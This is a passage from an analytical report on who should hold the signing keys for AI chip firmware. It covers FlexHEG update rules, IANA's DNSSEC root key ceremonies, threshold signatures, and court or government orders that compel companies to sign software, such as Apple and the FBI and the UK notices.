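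A simpler rule, which Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, would let updates loosen the restrictions but never tighten them. The states could get much the same result by making updates optional, since owners would then install only the versions they preferred to their current one. Aarne and Petrie describe a case where a ratchet might work. After a serious accident, governments agree that advanced AI is dangerous but don't know how dangerous. They put very strict firmware on new chips, banning all workloads above a moderate size, and then add exceptions as they learn which kinds are safe.

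If updates can only loosen restrictions, governments can't respond to a new danger with a new restriction, and nobody can make owners fix a security hole that lets them do more than the rules allow. As training methods improve, even work below the original limit could become dangerous, and governments couldn't lower the limit.

They would also protect owners from surveillance less than they seem to. If the first rules are very strict, owners will badly want exceptions. The approvers could put a popular exception and a new report in the same update, and many companies would install it voluntarily. Other owners could add to the pressure. Petrie and colleagues suggest that up-to-date chips might refuse to work with outdated ones, or to send them the newest models. An owner could then decline the update but would gradually lose access to other people's technology.

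The overview settles on a less ambitious plan. It concludes that the best way to keep chips from forcing their owners to report is probably to use FlexHEG only to verify claims, with no compulsory updates. Owners might also bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed time. Aarne and Petrie suspect that a verification agreement would also be more stable, because if one side cheats, the other can immediately stop complying. States could still sign updates jointly under this plan, which would stop any one of them from slipping in firmware that makes false reports, but they could no longer impose a new version through the chip.

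### Whether an owner can refuse to report

Aarne and Petrie claim that their verification mechanisms "would only enable deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance". Users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse, for example if the demand was illegal. If this is right, much of the worry about signing keys goes away, at least for chips that only report.

Knowing what one verifies is realistic if the firmware is open source and the owner can read each report before it leaves. It is harder with some of the checks that Petrie and Aarne describe in the engineering report, such as a classifier that uses power draw, memory and network traffic to estimate what kind of work a chip is doing. Keeping the classifier secret would make it harder for owners to fool, but Petrie and Aarne admit that secrecy wouldn't suit an agreement based on openness. They also suggest updating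 the classifier from time to time and running the new version over old logs to find violations that the earlier one missed. This is a sensible way to catch cheats, but a company storing a log can't know what somebody will later learn from it. The approvers could widen surveillance of past work by signing a better classifier, without collecting any new data.

The owner's freedom to refuse is weaker still. Aarne and Petrie explain in the same report that verification works because governments can threaten to punish those who don't verify, for instance by blocking further chip sales. The overview also acknowledges that a government could compel the owner. The government might therefore not let the owner refuse, even though the chip would. An owner could challenge an illegal demand where courts are independent, but in other places a refusal would mostly draw attention.

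Petrie and colleagues also described a stronger mechanism in 2024, in which the chip itself would make owners report. The guarantee processor could withhold a trained model until a regulator had signed a receipt for certain information, such as test results. The developer could read the report before sending it, but refusing to send it would mean losing the use of a model that might have cost a fortune to train. Such chips could therefore make refusal very expensive even without any threat from a government.

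Petrie and colleagues reply that governments don't need FlexHEG for surveillance, since they could let only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and order them to watch their customers. This argument is reasonable for a government and the companies under its own law, but it is weaker across borders. A foreign government can't normally order a cloud company to open its logs, and would have little reason to trust the logs if it could. FlexHEG is valuable for treaties because it would give foreign governments evidence they can trust. It could also let them learn much less than an inspector would, for example only that a training run stayed below a limit, as long as the approvers keep the reports that narrow.

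### When every approver is a state

Joint approval protects each state from the others, but it protects companies and citizens much less when the approvers all want the same thing. Suppose an update makes each chip report its hourly activity to the government of the country where it is located. Every approver gains information about companies on its own territory and gives up little to its rivals, so none has to be coerced. In the five-approver example, this counts as a good update. If each state still has a 10% chance of refusing for some unrelated reason, the update has a 99% chance of passing under 3-of-5, 92% under 4-of-5 and 59% under 5-of-5.

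The main safeguard in the FlexHEG proposal is law. Petrie and colleagues suggest legal and perhaps constitutional limits on what the rules may contain, and Aarne and Petrie would have states commit to using the system only for genuine threats to international security. A court could enforce such limits only by forbidding its own government to sign an update. If updates needed all five signatures, one constitutional court could protect owners in all five countries. The state with the strongest privacy law could then block a new reporting requirement, just as the least worried state could block a safety rule. Under 3-of-5, courts in three countries would have to reach the same decision to stop an update.

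Someone other than a government could also have a vote. Aarne and Petrie mention large companies, which could represent some chip owners but would also have an interest in weak rules. They also discuss dividing a state's votes among several independent representatives, who might include a privacy regulator or a member of the opposition, but they expect governments to make their representatives vote together.

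Setting different signature thresholds for different changes could be useful here. An update that lowered a limit on computation might need only the states' signatures, while one that made chips report more information would also need a signature from a body representing chip owners. Companies would gain less by capturing that body because it could not block a safety limit. However, someone would still have to decide which kind of update a file contained, and a skilled programmer can hide new reporting in what looks like a repair. The body also would not represent the people who rent the chips or those whose data the chips process.

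## How the internet's root signing key is held

FlexHEG's joint approval exists only as a design, but since 2010 people from many countries have helped guard the root key of DNSSEC, the system of signatures that protects internet domain names. The organisation that holds the key publishes its procedures, so outsiders can see how shared custody has worked in practice.

When somebody types a web address, a server called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address. Without signatures, an attacker could send the resolver a false answer and divert the visitor to another site. DNSSEC lets the resolver check the answer through a chain of signatures that starts at the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org and .jp. Each resolver stores the public half of the root key, much as an AI chip stores a hash of its maker's key.

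IANA, the office that manages the root zone, holds the private half of the root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names, runs IANA. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), the root key signs only a short set of public keys. One belongs to Verisign, an American company that uses the matching private key to sign the list of domains. Nobody may help guard both private keys. Even so, somebody who controlled the root key could sign a set containing their own key and then forge the rest of the chain.

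### A signing ceremony

The root key is kept at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. At each site it sits inside hardware security modules, and it leaves them only in encrypted form, for backup. IANA usually holds four signing ceremonies a year, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the 62nd in August 2026. A normal ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together, because neither can get in alone.
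2. Two "safe security controllers" open the safes that hold the security modules and the safe deposit boxes.
3. At least three of the site's seven "crypto officers", who come from outside ICANN and Verisign, open their boxes. Each box needs the officer's key and the administrator's key together, according to a mailing-list message that Kisteleki (2020) quotes in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*. It contains the officer's credential, such as a smartcard, in a numbered tamper-evident bag.
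4. The officers' credentials go into the security module one at a time. The third one activates the root key.
5. The participants check that the hash of Verisign's request matches the one they expect, and the module signs the key sets in it.
6. The administrator shuts the module down, and IANA sends the signed key sets to Verisign.

One ceremony normally covers three months, but no signature is valid for more than 21 days, so Verisign receives a series of signatures to use one after another.

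The smartcards also have a PIN, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 on every card and publishes it. Anyone who has three cards and can reach the security module can therefore use it, so the protection comes from the boxes, the safes and the other people in the room.

IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live and keeps the recordings online. Its *DNSSEC Information* page links to the scripts, logs and photographs, and to reports by independent auditors, who are not allowed to help guard the key.

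### What the quorum protects against

IANA's practice statement requires at least seven people in four roles to use the key. According to the statement, the chance of finding enough dishonest people in the right roles is below one in a million if 5% of them are dishonest. At that rate, the formula from the flexHEG example gives a 0.38% chance, or about one in 266, that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest. Conspirators would also need a dishonest controller for each safe. Two people can fill each of those posts, so the chance of finding both controllers is (1 − 0.95²)², or 0.95%, which lowers the combined chance to one in 28,000. If the conspirators also need one particular administrator and one particular witness, each with a 5% chance of being dishonest, the combined chance falls to about one in 11 million. The risk is higher if they can choose among several administrators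 and witnesses.

This calculation assumes that people become dishonest independently of each other. This assumption is reasonable for bribery, but not for an instruction from an employer. The administrator, witness and controllers work for ICANN or its affiliate, so their management could direct all of them at once, which would leave the officers as the only independent barrier.

IANA staff can bypass even this barrier in an emergency. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows them to drill open the deposit boxes, on film, if officers cannot attend and the current signatures are about to expire. If neither site is accessible, they may create a temporary key in another security module. The officers therefore make secret use of the key much harder, but they can't stop a determined ICANN from using it openly.

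That choice makes sense for the internet, because resolvers that check signatures would reject all signed names if the root signatures expired. The quorum is low for the same reason, so a normal ceremony can go ahead unless at least five of the seven officers at a site are absent.

Recovery needs a larger quorum. If every security module failed, IANA would have to restore the key from encrypted backups, and the key that decrypts them is split among another seven people, any five of whom can reconstruct it. The seven keep their shares in their own countries and must prove once a year that they still have them. They could not sign anything on their own, because IANA keeps the encrypted backups in its safes.

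### The people who hold the credentials

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 officers and seven recovery holders. The 21 come from 17 countries, including Brazil, China, Sri Lanka, Sweden, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign is ineligible. IANA invites applications from people in the technical community, and the representatives don't speak for their governments. China has no vote on the root key through the Chinese recovery holder, who has served since 2010.

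Seventeen of the 21 positions have changed hands at least once since 2010. IANA gave each new officer a box and credentials at a ceremony, without any change to resolvers. This is an advantage over putting each approver's public key in every chip.

### A jammed safe and nine months of signatures

In February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff found that they could not open one of the safes at El Segundo. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, said that the ceremony might move to Culpeper, where IANA has a complete replica. On 15 February, Davies (2020) reported in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that workers had opened the safe and begun fitting a new lock. The ceremony took place at El Segundo just over three days late. Verisign still had valid signatures to use, so the delay didn't affect resolvers.

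The pandemic was a harder test because most of the officers could not travel. For the April 2020 ceremony, IANA revised its practice statement, and four officers passed their credentials to IANA staff, according to Kühne's account for RIPE, Europe's regional internet registry. The officers followed remotely. Three credentials can activate the key, so IANA's own staff had enough to do so. The arrangement worked because the officers trusted the staff and anyone could watch, but the division of power between officers and staff was mostly symbolic for that ceremony.

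IANA also signed nine months of key sets instead of three. It held back the later ones and gave the last to Verisign in November, according to an announcement by IANA's cryptographic key manager (Pavez 2020). Olaf Kolkman, one of the officers, told TechTarget that signing each quarter limits the damage if somebody steals one of Verisign's keys, and that signing further ahead gives up some of that protection. An AI company that stockpiles operating licences makes a similar trade-off, although IANA kept the spare signatures from Verisign, the party that would use them.

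### Two changes of the root key

Changing an officer is easy because the root key stays the same, but when the root key changes, every resolver that checks signatures has to store a new public key. Many do this automatically. IANA publishes the new key in a set signed by the old key, and a resolver accepts it after seeing it there for 30 days. The wait gives people time to notice if someone who has stolen the old key tries to introduce a key of their own.

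ICANN planned to change the root signing key for the first time on 11 October 2017. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) explains that the organisation delayed the change because signals in the root server system, meant to show which keys resolvers had stored, were confusing. ICANN studied the signals, consulted the technical community and changed the key on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no problem serious enough to consider going back to the old key.

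IANA generated a successor in April 2023 but never used it, because new security modules required a new key. It generated that key in April 2024 and published it in the root zone in January 2025. In July 2026 ICANN said that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had accepted the new key, but resolvers that don't report could still fail.

The switch took place on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, ICANN announced four days later that the switch had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two complaints in user forums. An administrator said mail had stopped moving on servers with older versions of Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. An Asus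 router owner said the router's firmware contained only the old key, so name lookups failed when signature checking was on.

These problems were small for a change that affected the whole internet, but the preparation took almost two and a half years from the creation of the key. IANA will revoke the old key in January 2027 and plans to generate the next one that April. Domain Brief reports that ICANN wants the next key to use ECDSA instead of RSA, the older algorithm that the present key uses.

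IANA can act faster in an emergency. It aims to generate and publish a temporary key within 48 hours if somebody steals the current one. If the key is lost, Verisign should still have at least 33 days of signatures, which would give resolver operators about a month to install a replacement before any resolver without it stopped working.

### Three ways to share a signature

IANA keeps one complete signing key in a device that only a quorum can unlock. The FlexHEG scheme would instead give each approver a complete key and have the chip count signatures, as Caliptra already does with two parties. A threshold signature scheme combines features of both, since the holders have shares of a single key and together produce one signature, but the complete key need never exist anywhere.

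For example, suppose any two of three holders should be able to sign, and the secret key x is 5. A dealer chooses the line f(t) = 5 + 3t, whose value at t = 0 is the key, and gives the holders its values at t = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. One holder learns nothing about x, because a line through a single known point could have any value at t = 0. Any two holders have enough to determine the line, so holders 1 and 2 could recover the key as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

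They can also sign without recovering it. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer picks a random number r, derives a number c from r and the message by hashing, and computes

z = r + c × x.

Suppose holder 1 picks 6, holder 2 picks 9, and c is 4. Holder 1 sends 6 + 4 × (2 × 8) = 70, and holder 2 sends 9 + 4 × (−11) = −35. The sum is 35. A single signer with the whole key and r = 6 + 9 = 15 would get the same result, since 15 + 4 × 5 = 35. In practice the numbers have around 256 bits and wrap around at a fixed limit, so the random parts hide the shares.

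| | One key in a device that a quorum unlocks | Several independent signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip must check | One ordinary signature | k signatures against a list of n keys | One signature |
| Who could still act alone | Whoever controls the device and can get round the quorum | No approver, if k is at least 2 | No holder, unless somebody kept a copy of the whole key |
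| Whether outsiders see who approved | Only from records of the ceremony | Yes, from the signatures | Usually not from the signature |
| How to replace a holder | Issue a new credential | Change the list of keys in every chip | Issue new shares and erase the old ones |

The first technique suits DNSSEC because millions of resolvers only have to know one public key and check one signature. Its weakness is that the company or government that controls the building where the device is kept can try to break into the safes. If it succeeds, it can produce a signature that looks the same as one approved by three officers.

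With independent signatures, each approver can keep its key in its own country and use its own security module, so no single building contains enough keys to sign an update. However, replacing an approver means changing every chip, and a chip with permanent fuses may have room for only a few replacements.

A threshold signature avoids that problem but creates another. If holder 3 leaves, the other two can choose a new line that also starts at 5 and share out new values, without changing the public key. But the old values still lie on the old line, so a former holder who kept a share could combine it with another old share and sign. Everyone therefore has to erase their old shares, and nobody can prove they have.

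In the example, the dealer who created the shares knew the whole key and could have kept a copy. Holders who distrust each other would need to generate the shares jointly, which takes a more complicated protocol.

Designers can combine these techniques. Each of five states could keep its own signing key in a module that unlocks only when three of its seven officials act together, and the chip could require signatures from four of the five states. This would protect each state from a single corrupt official and the whole group from any one state.

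### Threshold standards and quantum computers

The Internet Research Task Force published RFC 9591 in June 2024. It specifies FROST, a threshold protocol for Schnorr signatures that works much like the example. The holders exchange messages in two rounds. Each holder uses a pair of random numbers instead of one, which blocks attacks by a holder who takes part in many signing sessions at once. The RFC is informational, not an official internet standard. It leaves joint key generation outside the main protocol and describes a trusted dealer in an appendix.

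FROST would not work with the firmware checks on current Caliptra chips, because it produces Schnorr signatures and Caliptra checks ECDSA signatures. Key holders can produce a Schnorr signature by adding their contributions together, but ECDSA requires multiplying secret values, which takes extra steps to do without revealing them. Cryptographers have developed protocols for this, and companies that store cryptocurrency use them. Signing is also easier to divide among key holders with RSA than with ECDSA, so the root key's planned move from RSA to ECDSA would make a future threshold version somewhat harder to build.

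NIST, the US standards agency that was to hold half of each Clipper key, published drafts of a call for threshold schemes in January 2023 and March 2025. The call asks cryptographers to submit schemes for others to study, including threshold versions of signatures that NIST has already approved. It will first produce reference material, and any standard would come later. As of 2026, chipmakers have a public specification for threshold Schnorr signatures but no finished NIST standard for threshold signing.

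AI chips that will be in use for many years also need signatures that a quantum computer can't forge. Caliptra uses either ML-DSA or LMS for this purpose, and with both it is awkward to split the signing key among several holders. An ML-DSA signer tests each attempted signature and discards it if it could leak information about the key. Several holders have to carry out that test together without revealing the failed attempts. Researchers have published threshold versions of ML-DSA for small groups, some of which produce signatures that pass the ordinary ML-DSA check. These versions are recent, and few people have used them outside research.

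LMS builds signatures from long chains of hashes, which have no simple structure that would let holders add up their contributions. A dealer could instead prepare shares in advance for each of the thousands of one-time keys that make up an LMS key. The holders could also compute the hashes jointly under encryption, but this is slow. They would also need a shared record of used one-time keys, so that no two groups signed with the same one.

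Independent signatures don't need this new cryptography, because each approver signs in the normal way. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, so five of them add about 23 kilobytes to a firmware file. That is negligible for firmware of many megabytes, but it would be a serious problem for DNSSEC, which has to fit its answers into small network packets. For AI chips, the main reason to prefer a threshold signature is that it makes approvers easy to replace. But independent signatures show who approved an update, which matters more if the approvers are states that distrust each other.

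### From root keys to firmware keys

A body that issued operating licences could copy IANA's methods with few changes. Like a root signature, a licence is short and expires, and the issuer knows months ahead when the next one is due. The issuer could sign a whole quarter's licences in one public ceremony. Two sites, regular practice and a reserve of signatures would reduce the risk that a broken lock at the licensing office stops chips around the world.

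Firmware is much harder to handle this way. The root key signs a handful of public keys, which specialists can check in minutes and anyone on the internet can look up afterwards. A firmware file may contain millions of instructions, and officers at a ceremony could confirm that everyone had the same hash without knowing what the code did. The screen might also show them something different from what the device signs, as later cases illustrate. Somebody would have to examine the source code and reproduce the build in the weeks before the ceremony, so most of the real approval would happen then.

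Publicity may also be harmful. IANA can safely show a key set on a live broadcast because the keys are public. But a public ceremony for an urgent security patch would alert attackers to a flaw, and a published file would help them find it. For this reason, AMD kept its 2024 microcode fix quiet for seven weeks. The approvers could film the ceremony and release the recording later, but until then chip owners would have no more evidence than they have now.

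Firmware approvers also could not always wait for a scheduled ceremony. IANA's policy is to be able to hold one with at least 30 days' notice. Under its 48-hour emergency plan it could move faster, but mainly by letting staff act without the officers. A firmware authority with the same plan would be most able to act alone when it claimed that an update was urgent, and that claim would also be its best excuse for slipping in a new report. Several independent approvers on call would be slower than a single company but harder to bypass. They might accept a small patch at short notice on condition that it expired unless a full quorum approved it within a month.

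The experience with key changes applies more directly. ICANN waited eight years to change the root key for the first time and had trouble telling which resolvers were ready. A chip designer could require a change of approvers every few years, so that people practise the procedure before an emergency. Chips could also wait 30 days before accepting a new list of approvers, as resolvers do with new root keys, to give owners time to object. But an isolated data centre might miss the announcement, and its chips would then reject later updates, like the router that had only the old key.

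IANA's legal position is the hardest part of its model to apply to AI chips. The operator, the company that signs the root zone and both sites are in the United States. Foreign officers can refuse to attend and can say publicly if something looks wrong, but their credentials are kept in boxes in the United States. Most countries have accepted this for DNSSEC, where a false signature in the normal root zone would be public and they could set their own resolvers to use another key. The owner of an AI chip usually can't replace the key in its fuses. A ceremony like IANA's would give some warning to a Chinese or European owner who feared an American order to Nvidia, but a security module in El Segundo would still be subject to American court orders.

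## Apple and the FBI: when a court orders a signature

The federal court whose district includes El Segundo has already ordered a company to sign software against its will. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI search an iPhone by writing software that would weaken the phone's protections. Syed Rizwan Farook had used the phone. He and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015 and died in a shoot-out the same day. His employer, the county health department, owned the phone and agreed to the search.

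### Why only Apple's signature would do

The FBI had a warrant and the phone, but not Farook's passcode. An iPhone encrypts its files with a key that depends on both the passcode and a secret 256-bit number fused into the phone at the factory, so the FBI couldn't copy the files and try passcodes on a faster computer. It had to guess on the phone itself, where Apple's software might destroy the key material after ten wrong guesses. The software also made the user wait between guesses, for up to an hour after the ninth, and accepted only passcodes typed by hand.

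Running altered software on the phone could remove these obstacles. But *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2016) explains that an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed. The FBI was in the same position as an Nvidia customer who wants to change a chip's firmware.

Pym's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) suggested a signed file that would load into the phone's temporary memory without changing the installed system or Farook's data. The file would turn off the erase function, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, and add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware needed. Apple's security guide listed that delay as about 80 milliseconds, so the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in 13 minutes, or all million six-digit ones in 22 hours.

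The order also required Apple to write the phone's unique identifier into the file, so that the file would run only on that phone. Apple's signature would cover the identifier, so a thief could not alter the file to run on another phone without invalidating the signature. But Apple could change the identifier and sign the file again, so the identifier would not protect other phones from later court orders.

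Apple could even have kept the phone and the file on its own premises while the FBI submitted passcode guesses remotely. The government did not ask for the signing key in this order, and it didn't need the key if a court could tell Apple how to use it.

### The All Writs Act and Apple's objections

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the Act to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. The company had done nothing wrong, but it was in a position to frustrate the investigation.

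According to the National Law Review, the government argued that only Apple could help, that the work would not burden it unreasonably, and that the FBI could not get past the phone's security without Apple's help. On the burden, the U.S. Attorney's Office pointed out that Apple routinely writes, signs and updates its operating system. It also noted that Apple licenses the system to customers and keeps ownership of it. A government could make much the same argument against a chipmaker that alone writes and signs its firmware.

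Apple asked Pym to cancel the order, calling it "unprecedented and oppressive" in a motion quoted in The Intercept's *Eight Memorable Passages From Apple’s Fiery Response to the FBI* (2016). It estimated that the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, according to the extract in emptywheel's *Working Thread Apple Response* (2016). That is at most 40 weeks of one person's work, a small burden for one of the world's largest companies. Apple's stronger argument about the burden was that once it had shown it could make such a file, investigators with other locked phones would ask for one too, and it would have to keep a team to build and guard the files.

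Apple also denied that the Act let a court "conscript and commandeer" a company, as MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) reports. Apple added defences under the First and Fifth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to Motherboard's *Here's Apple's Legal Response to the FBI*. American courts have treated computer code as speech, so Apple argued that an order to write code forced it to speak. It also argued that conscripting an innocent company violated the Fifth Amendment right to due process.

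The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the signature itself was speech because it expressed Apple's endorsement of the code. The government answered that adding functional code to a commercial product is not speech that the First Amendment protects. The endorsement argument is appealing for firmware, because customers take the signature to mean that the manufacturer vouches for the file. But the chip checks only a number, and a court might well decide that a message no person reads deserves little protection.

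### Two magistrates and no precedent

On 29 February 2016 James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, rejected a similar request in a drug case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist in the Execution*). He held that the All Writs Act did not let courts grant the government a power that Congress had considered and chosen not to give it. The phone in that case ran an older operating system, from which Apple could extract data without writing new software. His ruling was therefore broader than Apple needed in California, because it denied the government even the kind of help that Apple had often given before.

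The government appealed but dropped the case in April, when somebody supplied the passcode. It had already withdrawn its request in California. In *Statement of United States Attorney Eileen M. Decker on Government Request*, Decker said it did so only because a third party had helped the FBI unlock the phone. On 29 March Pym's court issued its *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) and dismissed both sides' motions as moot.

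A magistrate judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court decided the question in either case. If a court ordered Nvidia to sign special firmware, the company's lawyers could cite Orenstein's ruling, and the government's lawyers could cite the 1977 decision.

### Britain's secret notices

Apple could at least fight Pym's order in public. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to build and maintain a means of access that agencies can later use with a warrant. A judicial commissioner has to approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission.

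The Home Office gave Apple such a notice in January 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, the notice demanded access to data that users anywhere in the world store in iCloud, Apple's online storage. This description rests on "assumed facts". The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, adopted them so that it could discuss the law without confirming that the notice existed.

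In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in the UK. This optional feature encrypts most iCloud data with keys that only the user's devices hold. To read that data, Apple would have had to sign new software for those devices. Apple avoided this by withdrawing the feature, but it can now open far more of its British customers' data when it receives a warrant. According to The Record, Apple could not tell customers whether a notice was the reason, and said only that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would.

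In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported a new order that September. Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* explains that this order applied only to users in Britain. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

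Throughout this time, the Home Office refused to confirm or deny that it had given Apple a notice. In February 2026 the UK's information regulator upheld that refusal under freedom of information law, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026). The tribunal disagreed on 19 November. Its three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), found that the Home Office had not shown that confirming the notice would harm national security. Two of their reasons, reported in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), were that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers and that the government had let Apple brief senior American officials. The judges quote a letter from two members of Congress, which said that Apple could brief the vice-president and the attorney general but not Congress.

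Official confirmation had taken 22 months and came largely because the government had not kept its own secret. A less famous supplier might have complied without publicity.

The notice's content remains secret, and TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* notes that the ruling does not oblige the government to withdraw the notice. The government responded that Apple had lawfully helped police and intelligence agencies for years, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists Apple's five grounds, two of which would matter to a foreign chipmaker. Apple denies that the act allows Britain to order interception outside the country or to dictate which security features a company offers.

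### Australia and China

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 covers many kinds of technology companies, including some makers of components and software. Agencies can order a company to use an ability it already has, and the attorney-general can order it to build a new one. Neither order may require a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. The act doesn't count a weakness introduced only into devices connected with a particular person, unless it would endanger other people's information. The file that the FBI wanted might well have qualified for this exception. For AI chips, the act would favour a targeted update for one company over a change to every chip, although the company's tenants could argue that the update endangered their data.

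A Chinese key holder would have broader duties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and keep it secret. China's cybersecurity and counter-terrorism laws add duties to give the authorities technical help, which for internet companies can include decryption. Lawyers disagree about how much the intelligence law adds to these duties, but a company that wanted to refuse would be unlikely to get an independent hearing. Since 2021, suppliers of network products have also had to report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within two days. If such a supplier held a key to a governed chip and found a flaw in the chip, the Chinese state might learn of the flaw before most owners received the fix.

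| Law | What it can require | Who gives the order | May the company reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US All Writs Act | Help with a warrant; courts have not settled whether this includes new code | A judge | Yes, unless the court forbids it |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | A lasting means of access, including removal of encryption the company applied | The Home Secretary, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Only with permission |
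| Australian Assistance and Access Act | Use of existing abilities or building of new ones, but no systemic weakness | Agency heads, or the attorney-general for new abilities | Generally not; disclosure can bring up to five years in prison |
| Chinese National Intelligence Law | Support for intelligence work | Intelligence agencies | No |

### A similar order for an AI chip

A court asked to compel a chipmaker would probably find the burden smaller than the one Apple claimed. Apple would have had to write software it had never made before. If a governed chip already reports its location, it has code to collect, sign and send data, and adding a field might take an engineer a few days. If the firmware has a setting for how much to report, the manufacturer might only have to sign a new value. Each reporting function that a chipmaker builds for a good purpose therefore weakens its best practical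 argument against a later order to expand what the chip reports.

Such an order might be harder to carry out than Pym's. The FBI already held the phone and could load the file itself, whereas the owner of chips in a data centre may refuse the update. A court could get around a refusal by ordering the manufacturer to include the code in its next general release, but then every customer would receive the code and might find it.

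An owner's key, as in Caliptra, would not have protected Farook's data, since the county owned the phone and wanted the search to succeed. Such a key would also not protect a cloud company's tenants if the company agreed to help with a search.

Hardware can make some compelled signatures useless. Apple's later chips tie the key that protects a user's data to a measurement of the system software, so replacement software can't use the key until the user authorises the change. An AI chip could similarly lock a customer's stored model to the firmware that was running when the customer saved it. New firmware then couldn't open the model, even with a genuine signature, but it could still report on whatever the customer did next.

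### Counting the holders a state can compel

Suppose one government can compel c of the holders, either directly or through close allies. Under a k-of-n rule, any k holders can pass an update and any n − k + 1 can block it, so to deprive the government of both powers the designers must keep

c ≤ min(k − 1, n − k).

For a 3-of-5 rule, that means no government should be able to compel more than two holders. For a 4-of-5 rule, the limit is one. For a 2-of-2 rule, it is zero, because a government that can compel either holder can block a repair.

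| Arrangement | Can one government secretly compel an update? | How outsiders might find out | Can one government block a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sole holder | Yes, with one order | The holder goes to court or withdraws a product; customers notice a change | Yes |
| Five holders in one country, three needed | Yes, with three orders | The same ways, but more people know and could object | Yes |
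| Two holders in rival states, both needed | No, unless the foreign holder agrees or is deceived | The foreign holder publishes the file it refused to sign | Yes, either government |
| Five holders, three needed, no government able to compel more than two | No, with the same exception | Any holder outside its reach publishes the file | No |

Having several key holders in one country mainly makes a secret order more visible. A government would have to serve the order on three organisations, and any of them might challenge it, as Apple did. But one law can forbid all three to disclose the order, and a court that rejects the first challenge will probably reject the others. The extra holders help most if they include one that is likely to go to court, such as a civil-liberties group, but the government could still get the three signatures from the others.

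Only key holders in rival jurisdictions can make an order to sign impossible to carry out, and even then a government could deceive them. It could secretly order its own chipmaker to hide a reporting function in a security fix and ask the foreign holders to sign the fix. They could stop this only by finding the hidden function.

Where a holder keeps its key matters less than which governments can punish the holder. Apple is an American company, yet the first British notice reportedly covered its users worldwide. A Swiss company that held its key in Zurich but had an office and customers in London could face the same kind of demand. For a firmware key, a foundation with its staff, money and equipment in one country would be better than a multinational, whose signature several governments might be able to compel. Allied governments could also act together, so under a 3-of-5 rule, two American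 holders and one British holder could be made to sign an update that both governments want.

The iCloud dispute gives some idea of how far one government will protect another country's users. The US government objected strongly when the British demand covered Americans. After Britain issued a narrower order in September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the US administration was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw its demand, according to Carmichael and colleagues. A foreign keyholder might likewise refuse to sign an update that exposed its own country's companies but sign one that exposed only other countries' companies. It would have more reason to refuse if its own country's chips had to run the same code, with no features that activated only abroad.

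### Whether a state could forbid foreign co-signers

A government could require its manufacturers to make new chips that accept only domestic signatures, either through a procurement rule or as a condition of an export licence. A government that buys chips could refuse such chips. China, which summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, could tell its companies to avoid any chip whose firmware an American key holder can change alone.

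Sanctions could break up an existing arrangement. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei, and within days Google moved to stop supplying its Android apps and services for new Huawei phones. The department allowed updates for existing phones to continue under a temporary licence. A chipmaker that shared signing power with a Chinese institute could face similar restrictions. Even without sanctions, export rules might stop the chipmaker from showing the institute unpublished source code, and the institute would then have to refuse to sign or sign code it had not read.

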